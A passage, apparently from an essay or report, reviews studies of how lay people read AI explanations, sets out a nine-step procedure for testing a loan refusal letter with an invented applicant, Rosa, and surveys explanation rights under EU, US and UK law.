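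Palod and colleagues also write that these texts significantly increased false trust (the share of accepted answers that were wrong) compared with the answer alone, but in their table false trust is highest with the answer alone. They suggest that participants who saw only the answer knew too little to judge it. This is reasonable, but it means that the explanations helped.

The abstract's other main claim is that arguments on both sides were the only text that improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But people who read the trace made just as many correct judgements as people who read those arguments. The summary also led people to accept slightly more right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones than the answer alone did. On problems that people said they couldn't solve, 59 per cent of judgements were correct with the trace, compared with 57 per cent with arguments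 on both sides.

The significance tests compare every other version with arguments on both sides. They never test the trace or the one-sided justification against the answer alone, which is the comparison needed to support the abstract's first claim. Two results on people's judgements were significant. Arguments on both sides led to more correct judgements than the answer alone, and to less acceptance of wrong answers than the one-sided justification. The paper reports twelve such tests, so one significant result by chance would not be surprising. A simpler comparison in the same appendix puts the gain in correct judgements over the answer alone at 7.3 points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 17.0. Arguments on both sides also reduced acceptance of wrong answers compared with the answer alone and with the trace, but neither reduction was significant.

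If a model writes an explanation after it has answered, arguments for and against the answer probably expose more mistakes than a defence of it. Whether they are better than a trace depends on how often the model is wrong. If the acceptance rates in the table held for a system that is right 90 per cent of the time, then in every 100 answers, people who read arguments on both sides would accept about one fewer wrong answer than people who read traces, but they would reject about seven more right ones. That trade might be worthwhile for a medical diagnosis but not for a film recommendation.

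People's ratings were a poor guide to where the texts came from. After each problem, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The trace did worst on this question and the one-sided justification did best, although another model had written that justification without seeing how the first one reached its answer.

Participants who found a trace helpful judged the answer correct 87 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent when they found it unhelpful. The trace may have persuaded them, or they may have called it helpful because they already agreed with the answer. Their judgements were more accurate when they found the trace unhelpful (67 per cent correct) than when they found it helpful (56 per cent). A confused trace may therefore be a useful warning that the answer is wrong. There was almost no such difference with summaries. This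 would make sense if summarising removes the confusion, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

### When the reader can check the argument

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with university students in science and engineering. Model-written explanations did not measurably improve accuracy in one task but improved it greatly in another.

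The first task was a set of visual puzzles in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern. In one experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent with the AI's answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8 per cent, with the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale when they saw the explanation. Half of the experiment used written explanations and half used heatmaps, so fluent language wasn't the only possible cause of the rise in confidence.

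In the next experiment, 100 students in five groups of 20 worked on puzzles where the AI was right six times out of ten. Students without AI got 24.6 per cent right, and the groups with AI got between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent, about what they would have scored by copying every answer. When the AI was wrong, students who read written explanations found the right answer 16.2 per cent of the time, compared with 37.5 per cent for those who saw the AI's probability for each option. With so few students in each group, this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

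Cohen, Feng and Bloch have changed their account of these results. In an earlier abstract, they described a "Persuasion Paradox", in which fluent explanations raise confidence and reliance without reliably improving accuracy. They wrote that explanations substantially suppressed people's ability to recover from the AI's errors in the puzzles, and that showing probabilities did significantly better. In the revised paper, they report no significant difference between any of the kinds of support in the puzzles. Citing the earlier abstract as proof that explanations hide errors therefore relies on a claim they no longer make.

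The second task used logic questions from the entrance exam for American law schools. It involved 80 students in four groups, and the AI was again right on six questions out of ten.

| What students saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
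| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

In this study, the model's explanations helped people both to accept right answers and to correct wrong ones. Only the group that read them scored above the 60 per cent it would have got by copying the AI, and it was significantly more accurate overall than every other group. The evidence on correcting errors is less clear, because the paper prints identical test statistics for error correction and overall accuracy, so one of them may be a copying mistake. Even this group left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

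Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit questions posed in words, whereas for the puzzles people have to translate the explanations back into shapes. Another possible reason they give is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations for the puzzles and ChatGPT-5 wrote those for the law questions. A third is that in the law questions, unlike in the puzzles, the model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, which would make the probability useless as a warning. The experiments can't separate these causes.

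Explanations may also help when readers can check them. A law-exam question contains all the facts that its argument depends on, so a careful reader can compare each step with the text. The exam problems that Palod and colleagues chose were hard for their participants to check, and the benefits were smaller. The credit card experiment also fits this idea, since people were good at catching a wrong entry that they could compare with the applicant's profile. So does earlier research, summarised by Palod and colleagues, in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. These studies differ in too many ways to prove the point, but writers can still aim to make claims that readers can check. For example, Rosa's loan officer can check "The file records a missed payment in March" but not "the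 applicant's profile suggests elevated risk".

Many decisions at work are harder to check than the answer to an exam question. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes an experiment in which evaluators screened real entries to MIT Solve, a competition for projects that address social problems. AI recommendations without reasons improved their decisions. When the AI added a written rationale, evaluators followed its recommendations more often but did not make better decisions. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that the experiment involved 228 experienced evaluators and nearly 50 entries, and used the judgements of four human experts as the standard for a good decision. Whether a project should advance is partly a matter of opinion, and a fluent argument can be written for most entries.

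### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

A longer explanation can make people more confident in an answer even when its length is unrelated to whether the answer is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) had people judge language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions while varying the length of the explanations. People often overestimated how accurate the answers were, especially when the explanations were longer. This is a particular problem with language models because they can produce long explanations very easily, whereas a long explanation from a colleague is at least some evidence of effort.

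The same researchers found that people judged the answers more accurately when the style of the explanation matched the model's internal confidence. For example, the text could begin "I am not sure, but" when the model gives its answer a low probability. This takes little effort to add and is easy for a lay reader to understand, but it works only if the model's confidence indicates whether its answer is right. In the law questions that Cohen and colleagues used, matching the wording to the probabilities would have made many wrong answers sound certain.

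### Putting technical findings into words

A language model can also explain a different system or put a technical chart into ordinary language. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested this with 128 people and charts from seven invented decisions. The charts came from five explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP. Participants rated charts alone and charts with text that a language model had written from an image of the chart and some background information.

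With the text, people rated their understanding 0.35 points higher and their trust 0.26 points higher on five-point scales. Rated understanding improved in all seven scenarios, about equally for local and global explanations, and most among people who had seen the fewest such charts before. But these are people's own ratings, and the experiment had no comprehension questions to show whether they had read the charts correctly or whether the higher trust was deserved. Truss and colleagues also estimate how much of the rise in trust came through better perceived understanding, but acknowledge that their design can't establish this because they didn't vary understanding separately.

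Text of this kind might help people like the Indian health workers who misread the jaundice app, if they read it. But fluent text could also be wrong. It describes a chart, which may itself describe only a stand-in for the real model, and the text would sound just as confident if either step introduced a mistake.

To get closer to the real computation, researchers look inside language models for patterns of activity that correspond to an idea, such as late payment. They then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the output changes. A lender could put such a finding into plain language: "A pattern linked to late payments was active when the model read this application, and suppressing it changed the recommendation to approval." This statement describes a test of the model that another researcher could repeat, unlike a justification written afterwards.

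None of the experiments described here gave people an account of this kind, so they can't show whether lay readers would understand one or use it well, but there are reasons to expect difficulties. Somebody has to choose the label "late payments", and the pattern may also respond to things the label doesn't suggest, like the learned category that Zednik compared to the word "foolhardy". The account would be sound but far from complete, because many other patterns would have been active too. Rosa might also mistake it for a finding about her own payments. One could test for this by asking readers whether the sentence means that Rosa has paid late. It doesn't, because the model could have responded to a line in her application saying that she never had.

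## How is an explanation drafted, tried out and revised with its audience?

Most of the misreadings in the earlier studies came to light because a researcher sat down with people and asked what they saw. A lender, hospital or public agency can do the same before it releases an explanation, while there is still time to change the wording. The full procedure has nine steps:

1. Name the decision that the explanation has to support. Rosa must decide whether to accept the refusal, ask for a correction or apply again later. "Help applicants understand our AI" names no decision, so nobody could tell whether a draft had achieved it.
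2. Collect the questions people ask when they face that decision. Complaints and phone calls are a good source. In interviews, let people ask freely before showing them any list of questions.
3. Draft answers at two or three levels, such as a short letter, a page of data and the exact rule. Somebody who knows the model then checks that every sentence is true of it.
4. Watch one person at a time read the draft aloud, say what they are thinking, explain it back in their own words and say what they would do next. The tester doesn't help.
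5. Log each misreading in the reader's own words, next to the sentence that caused it and what the reader would have done as a result.
6. Revise, starting with the misreadings that would do the most harm, and check again that the text is true.
7. Retest with new people, because someone who has already worked out what the letter means can't show whether it is clear.
8. When these rounds stop turning up serious problems, compare the best versions on a larger number of people, using cases with planted errors.
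9. Keep checking after release. The lender can count how many refused applicants ask for a correction and how many turn out to be right, and it should retest the letter whenever the formula changes.

None of the studies in this section covers all nine steps, but together they show what researchers can learn from the early steps and where those steps go wrong.

### Two rounds on Rosa's letter

Suppose Rosa's lender follows this procedure. (The readers, their remarks and the results are all invented.) Its first draft has a front page, a second page listing the data it used, and a third page with the formula. The front page reads:

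> We have refused your loan application because of your level of debt and a recent missed payment. We would have approved it if your debts had been $12,000 or less. You may request a review of this decision.

Five people each play the part of Rosa, with a sheet setting out her finances. The log looks like this:

| Wording | What happened | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "We would have approved it if your debts had been $12,000 or less" | Three readers took this as a promise: "So I pay off three thousand and the loan's mine." | Say that it applies to the day she applied and promises nothing about the future |
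| "a recent missed payment" | One reader saw that Rosa's lapse was 14 months ago and thought the lender had mixed her up with somebody else | Name the creditor and the month |
| "You may request a review" | Two readers wouldn't bother: "They'll just put it through the computer again." | Say that a member of staff will check the facts, and that it is free |

The lender rewrites the front page:

> We have refused your loan application. The two things that counted most against you were the $15,000 you owe and a missed payment to Hartley Cards in October 2025. If either of these is wrong, you can phone us and a member of staff will check it for free. If you had owed $12,000 or less when you applied, we would have approved the loan. This is not a promise about any future application.

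Five new people read this version, and this time the tester plants an error. Their sheet gives Rosa's income as $52,000, but the second page of the lender's letter gives it as $36,000. With the right figure she would have scored 408 and got the loan. Four of the five miss the error because they check only the facts listed for checking on the front page, the debt and the missed payment. They find both correct and put the letter down. The new disclaimer also leads two readers to conclude that there is no point in paying anything off, since the lender can refuse them anyway.

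So the lender revises the page again:

> We have refused your loan application. We used these facts about you:
>
> - Income: $36,000
> - Debts: $15,000
> - Credit history: four years
> - Missed payments in the past two years: one (Hartley Cards, October 2025)
>
> If any of them is wrong, phone us and a member of staff will check it for free.
>
> Your debts and the missed payment counted most against you. If you had owed $12,000 or less when you applied, we would have approved the loan. Under our current rules, owing less always raises your score. The rules may change, so ask us before you apply again.

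This version is longer than the first draft, and nobody has tested it yet. Some readers may now think that all four facts counted against Rosa. A change meant to correct one misreading can cause another, so every revision needs another round of testing.

Readers also suggest their own wording. They are the best judges of whether a sentence is clear, but they can't tell whether it is true of the model, so the lender can't always use what they suggest. In the second round, one person proposes, "Just say you turn down anyone who owes over $12,000 and has missed a payment." This is the clearest sentence anyone has come up with, but the lender has no such rule.

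### What five readers can show

Five people sounds like far too few to learn anything from. But the purpose of a small round is to find faults, and a common fault is hard to miss. If a share *p* of all readers would stumble over a sentence, the chance that at least one of *n* readers does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a problem affects 30 per cent of readers, the chance that at least one of five readers will have it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent.

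| Share of readers with the problem | Chance of seeing it with 5 readers | With 10 readers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 83% | 97% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% |

Testing an explanation on five readers, revising it, and testing it on five more is usually more useful than testing it once on ten. A reader who gets stuck on the first sentence may never reach a problem in the third, so fixing the first sentence can reveal the later problem.

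The calculation assumes that the tester recognises every misreading. If testers miss half of them, the chance of finding the problem drops from 83 per cent to 56. The calculation also assumes that the five people resemble the real audience. Suppose a sentence confuses 30 per cent of second-language readers and no one else, and these readers make up a tenth of applicants. Only 3 per cent of all applicants then have the problem, and five readers picked at random would reveal it 14 per cent of the time. Five second-language readers would reveal it 83 per cent of the time, so it helps to recruit people who are likely to struggle.

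The same five readers can't show which of two letters is better. Suppose 30 per cent of people misread letter A, only 15 per cent misread letter B, and five people read each. Letter A will get more misreadings in 58 per cent of such tests, the two will tie in 26 per cent, and the worse letter will look better in the remaining 16 per cent. Even if none of the five misreads a letter, the true rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, since a fault that common has a 5 per cent chance of staying hidden (0.55⁵ = 0.05). Ranking two letters takes hundreds of readers, as the earlier calculation of sample sizes showed.

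### Which facts belong on the first page

The planted income error went unnoticed in the invented second round because the figure was on page two. Something similar happened with real readers in *Better Together?* (2024), a study of explanation cards by Schmude, Koesten and colleagues. They gave 43 people without technical training a set of cards about the AMS algorithm, the Austrian system for predicting job-seekers' chances of finding work. Eight groups of three to five people used the cards together, and twelve people used them alone.

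The 36 paper cards each had a question and a short answer. They covered data, system details, usage and context, with three levels of detail for each topic. The researchers tried out the cards and the procedure on three pilot groups, which did not include the study's participants. In the study, everyone read a mock newspaper article and received the basic cards and an overview of the rest, which they could ask for at any time. They then answered four questions about an invented job-seeker called Harald, such as whether he could correct his data and which group the system would put him in. Finally, they decided whether the employment service should use the system.

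People liked choosing what to read, but some said the information they considered most critical was at the third and deepest level. The basic cards showed only roughly how much each feature counted, and readers had to ask for a more detailed card to get the exact weights. One group couldn't reconcile the rough weights with the exact ones and settled for a guess about Harald. None of the groups worked out his score, although several people working alone did.

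Seeing the weights could decide how people voted. One social counsellor had favoured the system until they saw how it treated women, and then told their group, "I was really shocked at what was in there." Three of the four members of that group switched from yes to no. Another group mostly read the cards about data, and three of its four members switched from no to yes. The groups differed in other ways, since the second group's members were retired and felt that the system would never affect them. But a group's verdict may depend on which cards it happens to ask for, which is worrying.

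Schmude and colleagues sorted the cards by how detailed and difficult they were. Sorting them by consequence would suit progressive disclosure better. The short sentence "Being a woman lowers the predicted chance" could then go on the first card, while the arithmetic behind it could stay on the third.

In spring 2021, the research firm BritainThinks ran a three-phase study for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government body, asking members of the public what public agencies should disclose about their algorithms. It recruited 36 people with varied backgrounds and views on technology, and 32 finished. Participants discussed three scenarios: a system that scores video job interviews, one that decides where to send police officers, and one that checks number plates in a car park. They then designed prototype notices with the moderators.

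BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021) reports that participants wanted every kind of information to be available somewhere, but expected to look at it only if something went wrong. They settled on two tiers. The first covers what the algorithm does, why the agency uses it and how to ask a question. For high-stakes uses, participants wanted the agency to give them this information directly, for example in a letter. The second tier contains everything else, for anyone who looks for it. According to Data in Government's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard* (2021), the government's standard followed this recommendation, with basic information for non-experts in one tier and detail for journalists, academics and campaigners in the other.

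Discussions with participants revealed things that a ranking exercise had missed. When participants ranked nine kinds of information on their own, contact details came sixth. In the later discussions, as they thought about what they would do if something went wrong, contact details moved into the first tier. The discussions also showed that many participants misread "data" as their own personal data and thought about who might get hold of it. The researchers had meant all the information the algorithm uses, including what its developers trained it on, so BritainThinks added data privacy as a separate category.

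The testing had two limitations. The people who commented on the finished prototypes had spent weeks learning about the subject and designing them, so the study couldn't show how someone seeing a notice for the first time would interpret it. Nobody had to use a notice to answer a question or find a mistake, either. Participants rated their understanding of the research content at 7.9 out of 10 on average, but this is a self-assessment and doesn't measure how well they understood the notices.

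Some of the preferences were also very close. BritainThinks reports that people preferred simple information to detailed technical information about decisions affecting them, but only by 12 people to 10 (38 and 31 per cent of 32). The researchers warn against generalising from such small numbers.

I would be even more cautious about letting preferences decide where the risks go. Some participants didn't want to read about them, and one said, "I'd rather not know risks and just go with it." Risks ended up in the second tier for most uses. But if a system often misreads number plates, a driver who has been wrongly fined needs to know that, even if they would feel calmer not knowing.

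### Watching what people do with the explanation

People can praise an explanation in an interview and still misuse it at work, so it helps to watch them do a realistic task. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this with 12 ward managers or assistant managers who plan shifts, and four nurses. They tried a prototype that forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent, and suggested changes to the schedule. Participants thought aloud as they used it and wore eye-tracking glasses. The researchers had developed the prototype in stages, with help from an experienced shift planner.

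One version of the forecast had a shaded band around the line. A wide band meant an uncertain forecast, and a note behind an information button explained this. When the researchers asked for the most uncertain day, many participants still looked for the band's highest point. Participants scored 0.94 at finding the days that needed action, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises missed and wrongly named days. They scored only 0.38 at finding the days when the care-needs forecast was most certain, and 0.31 at finding the days when the absence forecast was least certain.

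Adding a note, often a designer's first response to a misreading, didn't fix this one. Even people who understood the band asked what to do about it. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest replacing the band with a written warning and a practical step, such as arranging spare staff for an uncertain day. This states the meaning on the screen, so the planner has less to work out.

The band also lowered the planners' confidence in their decisions, from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Lower confidence is appropriate when a forecast is uncertain, but the planners had mostly misread which days were uncertain, so they probably became less sure without knowing which days needed more care.

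The other half of the study tested reasons for the system's advice. Participants saw six suggested changes with a short reason for each, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without. They liked the reasons, and 32 of their 49 remarks about explanations in this part of the study were positive. But they accepted about as many suggestions with reasons (4.5) as without (4.4), and were equally confident.

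With reasons on the screen, though, the share of time they spent looking at the schedule fell from 73 to 65 per cent, while the share spent on the advice rose from 19 to 24 per cent. Rollwagen and colleagues infer that the reasons replaced checking the schedule and served mainly as reassurance.

This would be a serious fault, but the eye tracking doesn't establish it. The reasons gave people more text to read, so the share of time they spent on the schedule would fall a little even if they checked it just as carefully. The change in the number of seconds spent on the schedule was not reliable, and people still spent most of their time there. The study also counted how many suggestions people accepted but didn't assess whether they were right to accept them. Including a few deliberately bad suggestions would have shown whether planners who were given reasons let more mistakes through.

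Another approach is to build the checking into the explanation. Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2024) designed "explorable" explanations that let community health workers in India compare what they expect the AI to do with what it does. *ASHABot* (2024), which reports on a chatbot for such workers, credits these explanations with reducing overreliance.

Explorable explanations could also make testing easier. Rosa's lender could put its formula behind a simple form and ask readers to predict the result of changing a figure before they change it, so that they can't look up the answer first. Each wrong prediction would reveal something about the reader's mental model, including mistakes the reader would never have thought to mention.

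### Who takes part, and on what terms

Written explanations and questions exclude people who find reading hard. In *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI Used in Homeless Services*, Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023) used comics instead. They met 21 people in a US county where an algorithm helps decide who gets housing first. Twelve were or had been homeless, four worked for the county and five for non-profit services.

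The algorithm uses the county's records to predict what will happen to a person over the next 12 months without housing. It estimates their chances of making more than four emergency-room visits, of staying in hospital for their mental health and of going to jail. It turns these estimates into a priority score from 1 (lowest) to 10 (highest). The county had published long technical reports about the algorithm. Kuo and colleagues turned them into eight short comics, each about one design choice, such as what the algorithm should predict or which data it should learn from. They had the county check the comics for accuracy.

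Each comic stopped at a blank panel with a question. The participant suggested what should happen, heard a few anonymous ideas from earlier participants, and then usually saw what the county had actually done. The main character had no stated gender and no connection to the participant, so people could talk about homelessness without having to talk about themselves.

The participants gave detailed criticism. County workers pointed out that some people go to the emergency room to get out of the cold, while others stop going when their health gets worse. People who have had bad experiences in hospitals avoid them, so they leave few records and may get a low score. One county worker said that "the lack of engaging in a service is not a lack of need". Participants in the credit card experiment struggled to recognise a bad rule, but those in the comics study knew from experience what a good decision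 would look like, which probably helped. The study had no comparison group to show how much the comics added to an ordinary interview.

The comics were useful to the participants too. One woman decided to send the county new medical documents to improve her chances of housing. She had previously tried to update her information by phone but couldn't reach anybody. An explanation that invites people to correct their data, as Rosa's letter does, is useful only if they can reach somebody to correct it.

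Kuo and colleagues met participants one at a time because an unhoused person may not speak freely in front of the county worker who runs the assessments. They passed on anonymous comments, which gave participants some of the benefit of a discussion without that risk. In the card study, which used groups, job counsellors and trainers who knew one another shared out the cards and explained them to each other. In the two groups made up mostly of job-seekers, people gave up. One said they were "too stupid for that", and another compared the cards to letters from a court: "I understand every single word, but I don't understand the context." The group of retired people agreed to support the system partly to keep the peace. One member voted yes "not because I've changed my mind, but because I want an overall solution".

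People who worked alone got about 3.2 of the four questions about Harald right, on average, compared with about 2.2 for people in groups. The comparison isn't fair, because eleven of the twelve people working alone had been to university, against about half of the group members, and they had 20 minutes for the questions instead of 15. Another reason to look for misreadings one reader at a time is that once somebody in a group has said aloud what a sentence means, the others can't show how they would have read it. A group of five is therefore closer to one reader than to five in the fault-finding calculation. Groups are better suited to deciding whether an agency should use a system at all, since people working alone said they missed hearing other views. Schmude and colleagues make much the same contrast in the 2026 journal version of the card study, and the earlier version recommends combining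 the two settings.

Some practical matters also affect who turns up and what they say:

- **Payment.** Kuo and colleagues paid $60 for sessions that lasted 108 minutes on average, an amount that county staff with experience of such sessions had recommended. The card study paid €30 for a group session and €20 for an hour alone. Without payment, a study mostly attracts people with spare time and strong opinions. The money shouldn't depend on finishing the tasks or saying anything helpful. Practitioners need paid time as well, because, as the George Institute for Global Health's *AI designs Community health workers* (2025) points out, new technology has often given health workers more tasks.
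- **Literacy.** Reading aloud can humiliate someone who reads poorly. The tester can offer to read the letter out and ask the person to stop them whenever something is unclear. If many people need this, the lender should also offer the explanation by phone.
- **Translation.** A translated letter is a new version and needs its own readers. Asking a second translator to turn it back into English catches some mistakes, but not all. The Hindi word that one health worker took to mean "prophecy" could easily come back as "prediction", and the translation would seem perfect.

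### When participants want the system withdrawn

A serious objection is that these sessions are a way of winning consent for the system being explained. A lender can ask people to improve its refusal letter without asking them whether it should score applicants by formula. If it then announces that it developed the letter "with our customers", people may think that customers approved of the system.

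Research on public participation gives the objection some support. Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Stakeholder Participation in AI*, analysed 56 papers and interviewed 12 people who had written some of them. Several interviewees in the public sector said legislation required the AI tool they were working on, so participants could discuss how an agency would use it but not whether it should. Project organisers also nearly always decided who counted as a stakeholder, what part each would play and whether the stakeholders had to agree.

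Participants often want to discuss whether a system should be used at all. Some of those who read the housing comics rejected the idea of ranking people for housing and said that the county should provide more of it or prevent homelessness. Others accepted that somebody had to set priorities but thought the algorithm measured the wrong thing, since emergency visits, hospital stays and jail are costly for institutions but may be poor measures of how much a person is suffering. By then the county had used the algorithm for more than two years. Workers remembered information sessions before its release but no follow-up afterwards. A few service providers contacted the county after the study to press for improvements, but Kuo and colleagues leave how agencies should act on such feedback to future research. They recommend holding the sessions before anyone builds the system, when it is still easy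 to change course.

In the card study, seven of the eight groups and ten of the twelve people working alone voted against the employment algorithm, which the employment service had already put on hold. These votes show why approval is a bad measure of an explanation. The counsellor who turned against the system after seeing its weights had learned something true and important about it. An agency that wanted support would have counted the card showing those weights as a failure and might have rewritten it.

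Testing letters can still be useful despite the objection. Refused applicants will keep receiving them for as long as the lender uses its formula, and even someone who wants the formula withdrawn needs to be able to find a mistake in their own file. But the lender must not present one kind of agreement as another. It can tell participants at the start what their comments could change, what has already been decided elsewhere, and by whom. It can pay critics the same as everyone else, log requests to withdraw the system separately, and publish those requests along with the changes to the wording. It can also say who will reply to the requests and by what date.

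If three of the ten people who tested Rosa's letter say that the lender shouldn't score anyone this way, they are objecting to the system, not misreading the letter. Their objection should go to whoever has the power to switch the system off, and it would be wrong to reword the letter until they stop raising it.

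## What level of explanation does the law ask for?

Rosa's lender tested its letter voluntarily. A real lender also has to consider what the law requires it to tell a refused applicant, and whether anyone will check that the applicant understood.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The most detailed European ruling is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, case C-203/22, 27 February 2025). An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CK asked the firm how it had assessed her. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions based solely on automated processing.

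Dun & Bradstreet sent CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. According to the Vienna court that later handled the case, this information suggested very good credit, although the actual assessment was that she couldn't be trusted with €10 a month. The firm argued that it didn't have to say more because the details were a trade secret.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what information the firm still had to give CK. The expert wanted the firm to disclose the data, the mathematical formula, the value given to CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information.

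The Court of Justice said that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, in a concise and intelligible form, so that she can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the computation is concise and intelligible enough. The company must give an explanation even if the system is complex. The Court added that, for a credit profile, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

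The Court based this on the purpose of the explanation, which is to help people use their GDPR rights to express their view of an automated decision and contest it. They can't do so effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. The Court also held that the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, which scholars had debated for years, partly because the phrase "explanation of the decision" appears only in the regulation's non-binding preamble.

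The ruling excludes the descriptions of Rosa's refusal at both ends of the table. The statement of purpose fails because it doesn't tell her which data the lender used. The exact rule fails on its own if it is complex, though a lender may add it to a readable explanation, and a rule as short as Rosa's might pass. The Court wants the levels in between, which give the data used, some account of how they led to the result, and perhaps a counterfactual. The final version of Rosa's letter has all of these, but it never mentions that a formula scored her, which the same article of the GDPR would entitle her to know. None of the lender's test readers would have noticed the omission, because the test could only reveal misreadings of what the letter did say.

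The words "actually applied" also make soundness a legal requirement. An explanation based on a stand-in model, such as LIME's, describes a procedure that the company didn't use. A lender could test a counterfactual on the real model before sending it, which may make counterfactuals the safer choice for explaining a black box.

The ruling does less to help people check whether an explanation is true. CK apparently received a clear, short and false account, and noticed only because it contradicted the refusal. The Vienna court had asked whether people must get enough information to verify an explanation. The Court of Justice replied that CK could check her own data through a separate right of access, and that the firm must explain why its actual result differed from the one it sent her. It didn't require the firm to give her the means to verify that new explanation. If a company claims that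 the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. In those cases the regulator or court can demand the formula and check the explanation, but otherwise the applicant mostly has to trust it.

### Two newer European rights

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, that person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

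Requiring an explanation of the system's role is useful, because people in the credit card experiment who saw the exact rule were worse at identifying that role. A lender could satisfy the GDPR ruling by explaining its formula well and still leave Rosa unsure whether a member of staff had looked at her application.

It is hard to say whether Article 86 applies yet. The article kept the AI Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (available on EUR-Lex), postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For the uses that Article 86 covers, such as recruitment and credit, these rules now start on 2 December 2027. Two further rules cover systems already in use by then, including every system in use today. The Act will apply to private companies' systems only if their design changes significantly after that date, and systems meant for public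 authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

On the most natural reading, Article 86 is formally in force as of December 2026, but almost nobody can use it. A lawyer could argue otherwise, since the preamble to the Omnibus says the delay is meant to give companies more time to meet the technical requirements and doesn't mention taking a remedy away from the people affected.

Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law already grants the right. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, concludes that it will therefore not cover credit scoring, which the revised Consumer Credit Directive covers. That directive entitles consumers to a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the directive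 has applied since 20 November 2026 and also lets consumers request human intervention and a review. These rights apply whenever automated processing was involved, whereas the GDPR right applies only to solely automated decisions. If Rosa lived in Vienna, the directive would probably give her her strongest right.

Górski doubts that technical explanations will help Rosa much under any of these laws, and calls them a "regulatory fiction" when they satisfy the rules without giving people anything they can act on. He wants lenders to justify decisions by legal and social norms and also explain how the system reached them. That justification could help Rosa, because her letter could describe the joint penalty perfectly without telling her why having both a large debt and a missed payment should take 40 points off her score.

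The danger is that a justification is easy to write for almost any decision, especially with a language model's help. But if a lender has to commit to a reason, a court or an ombudsman can reject it, so a justification is more useful in a dispute than in a letter that nobody follows up.

### Specific reasons in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must either give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them that they can request these. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. According to the official commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and lenders can name a factor without describing how or why it counted against the applicant.

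The law requires an explanation at the level of the features that weighed most, with very little detail. The lender does not have to give a counterfactual or describe the procedure. Under the commentary, the lender can pick the main reasons in more than one way. It can compare the applicant with people who only just passed or with all applicants, and the two comparisons can produce different lists.

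Regulation B includes a sample form of common reasons, and lenders may be tempted to pick whichever seems closest. One of them, "excessive obligations in relation to income", seems to fit Rosa, but her lender's formula adds points for income and subtracts points for debt without comparing the two. In 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, warned lenders that choosing a reason from the form is not enough if it isn't the real one, and that using a complex algorithm doesn't exempt them. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but lenders must still give specific reasons because the Act itself requires it.

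### Rules that start from the reader

The UK's Consumer Duty, which the FCA introduced in July 2023, requires financial firms to give retail customers information that they are likely to understand and that equips them to make effective, timely and properly informed decisions. It doesn't list what a refusal letter must contain. Where appropriate, firms must test communications before sending them, and they must monitor the effects afterwards. The rules let firms choose the method, so a firm could test understanding by asking people whether they found the letter clear, which earlier experiments showed to be a poor measure.

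Two other documents set out different explanations for different audiences. IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from an engineers' association, defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for groups such as users, the public, safety certifiers and accident investigators. For users, level 1 is written information and level 2 is interactive training material. At level 3, the system can explain what it has just done. At level 4, it can answer questions about what it would do in a given situation, and at level 5 it explains itself continuously and adapts to the user.

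These levels describe what a system can do more than how abstract its explanations are. Level 3 corresponds roughly to a local explanation, and level 4 to letting Rosa try out other figures. The standard is practical because an assessor can check whether a system has each function, but a system could reach level 5 and still confuse all its users.

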